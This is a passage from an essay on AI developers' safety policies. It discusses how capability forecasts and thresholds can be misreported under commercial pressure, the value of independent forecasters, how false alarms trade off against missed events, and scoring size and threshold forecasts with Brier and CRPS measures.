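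Probabilities are even easier to adjust. Suppose a developer must act if its forecast reaches 10%, believes the chance is 12%, and reports 9%. No outsider could show that the report was wrong. A proper scoring rule is supposed to encourage honesty, but the expected penalty on the Brier score is only (0.12 − 0.09)², or 0.0009. Scoring rules work for forecasters who care mainly about their scores, but a company deciding whether to restrict its own $100 million project has much more at stake.

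There is some evidence that this kind of pressure is real. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that reaching a higher threshold under the old policy would have required very costly protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Karnofsky also thought the old policy put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic responded by making fewer unconditional promises and publishing more about its risks. Williams and Freund think honesty about constraints is better than promises the company wouldn't keep, but they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

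Having independent forecasters make the forecast would address the incentive more directly, because they would not have to pay for the safeguards. They would need access to confidential results. The developer could still make its own forecast, and a large gap between the two would justify a closer look. Anderson-Samways and colleagues similarly want outsiders to check individual test results as well as the testing methods, starting at a lower level of danger than Anthropic had planned.

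False alarms are harder to deal with, because a good policy will produce many of them. Roulston and Smith studied what happens when false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. In their simplest model, all forecast probabilities are equally common, and the share of people who obey a warning equals the cut-off, which is the lowest probability at which the forecaster issues one. If protection costs very little relative to the loss, the ordinary rule is to warn at almost any probability. But so few people would obey such frequent warnings that the best cut-off is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. When high-probability forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the cut-off hardly helps, saving less than 5% in their calculations.

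A policy can reasonably use a low probability for starting internal work and a much higher one for calling on the rest of the world to act. A developer's managers can order work on a safeguard to begin at a 10% chance, and tell staff to expect most of these early starts to prove unnecessary. They can't order governments or competitors to act, and Karnofsky fears that if Anthropic paused on its own without strong evidence of danger, most people would see it as crying wolf.

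A company that could survive an average year's losses but not a catastrophe should accept more false alarms than would minimise its average loss. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes about one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. To minimise the average loss, the forecaster should give false alarms on 8% of the safe days, but to minimise the losses in an unusually bad month, the best rate is 23%. With the forecasting system in his example, the higher rate would catch about 75% of the events instead of 46%.

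### A division of labour

The evidence suggests that a safety policy should use the two kinds of forecast for different purposes. This is an inference, since none of the main developers' policies yet combines them this way.

Size forecasts are better suited to planning. In the 12-point example, the developer can use the size forecast to decide how often to test. On the old trend, quarterly tests would allow an expected gain of 3 points between tests, but on the doubled trend the developer would have to test about every six weeks to keep the gain that small. The developer can also use the forecast to set the width of the buffer, which would be about 14 points if the developer accepts a 10% risk and puts a 30% chance on a doubled trend. The forecast also helps the developer decide when to start work on a safeguard that takes six months. At the old pace, the index would reach the threshold in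 a year, so the work could wait another six months, but at double the pace it would have to start today.

Threshold forecasts are better for deciding when a duty begins and for holding the developer to it. The policy could require work on the safeguard to start once there is at least a 10% chance that a named outside tester will measure a 12-point gain in the next model by a given date. It could set a lower probability for preparation that takes little effort and a higher one for restricting a release. Anthropic's November announcement did not include a probability or a date.

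Forecasters should derive both kinds of forecast from one distribution. Otherwise a developer could plan for slow progress in one document and warn of a likely crossing in another. The LEAP panel's time-horizon forecasts contain a similar inconsistency. For a danger with no good index, forecasters can give a distribution for something measurable, such as how much a model raises novices' success rate in a laboratory. They can also give the probability that a named panel will judge the threshold crossed.

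The developer should publish the distribution, the trigger and the scoring method before it tests the model, but it can still keep its training methods secret.

Once the outcome is known, somebody outside the company should score both kinds of forecast, because scoring only one can favor the wrong forecaster. Suppose the next model gains 9 points and doesn't cross the threshold. The forecaster who ignored the possible acceleration and gave a 7% chance of crossing it gets a Brier score of 0.004, which is better than the 0.04 for the forecaster who allowed for acceleration and said 20%. But the second forecaster had the better picture of how fast the models were improving, with a CRPS of 1.3 points on the size of the gain, compared with 1.8 for the first. A developer that kept only the yes-or-no record would learn to trust the first forecaster.
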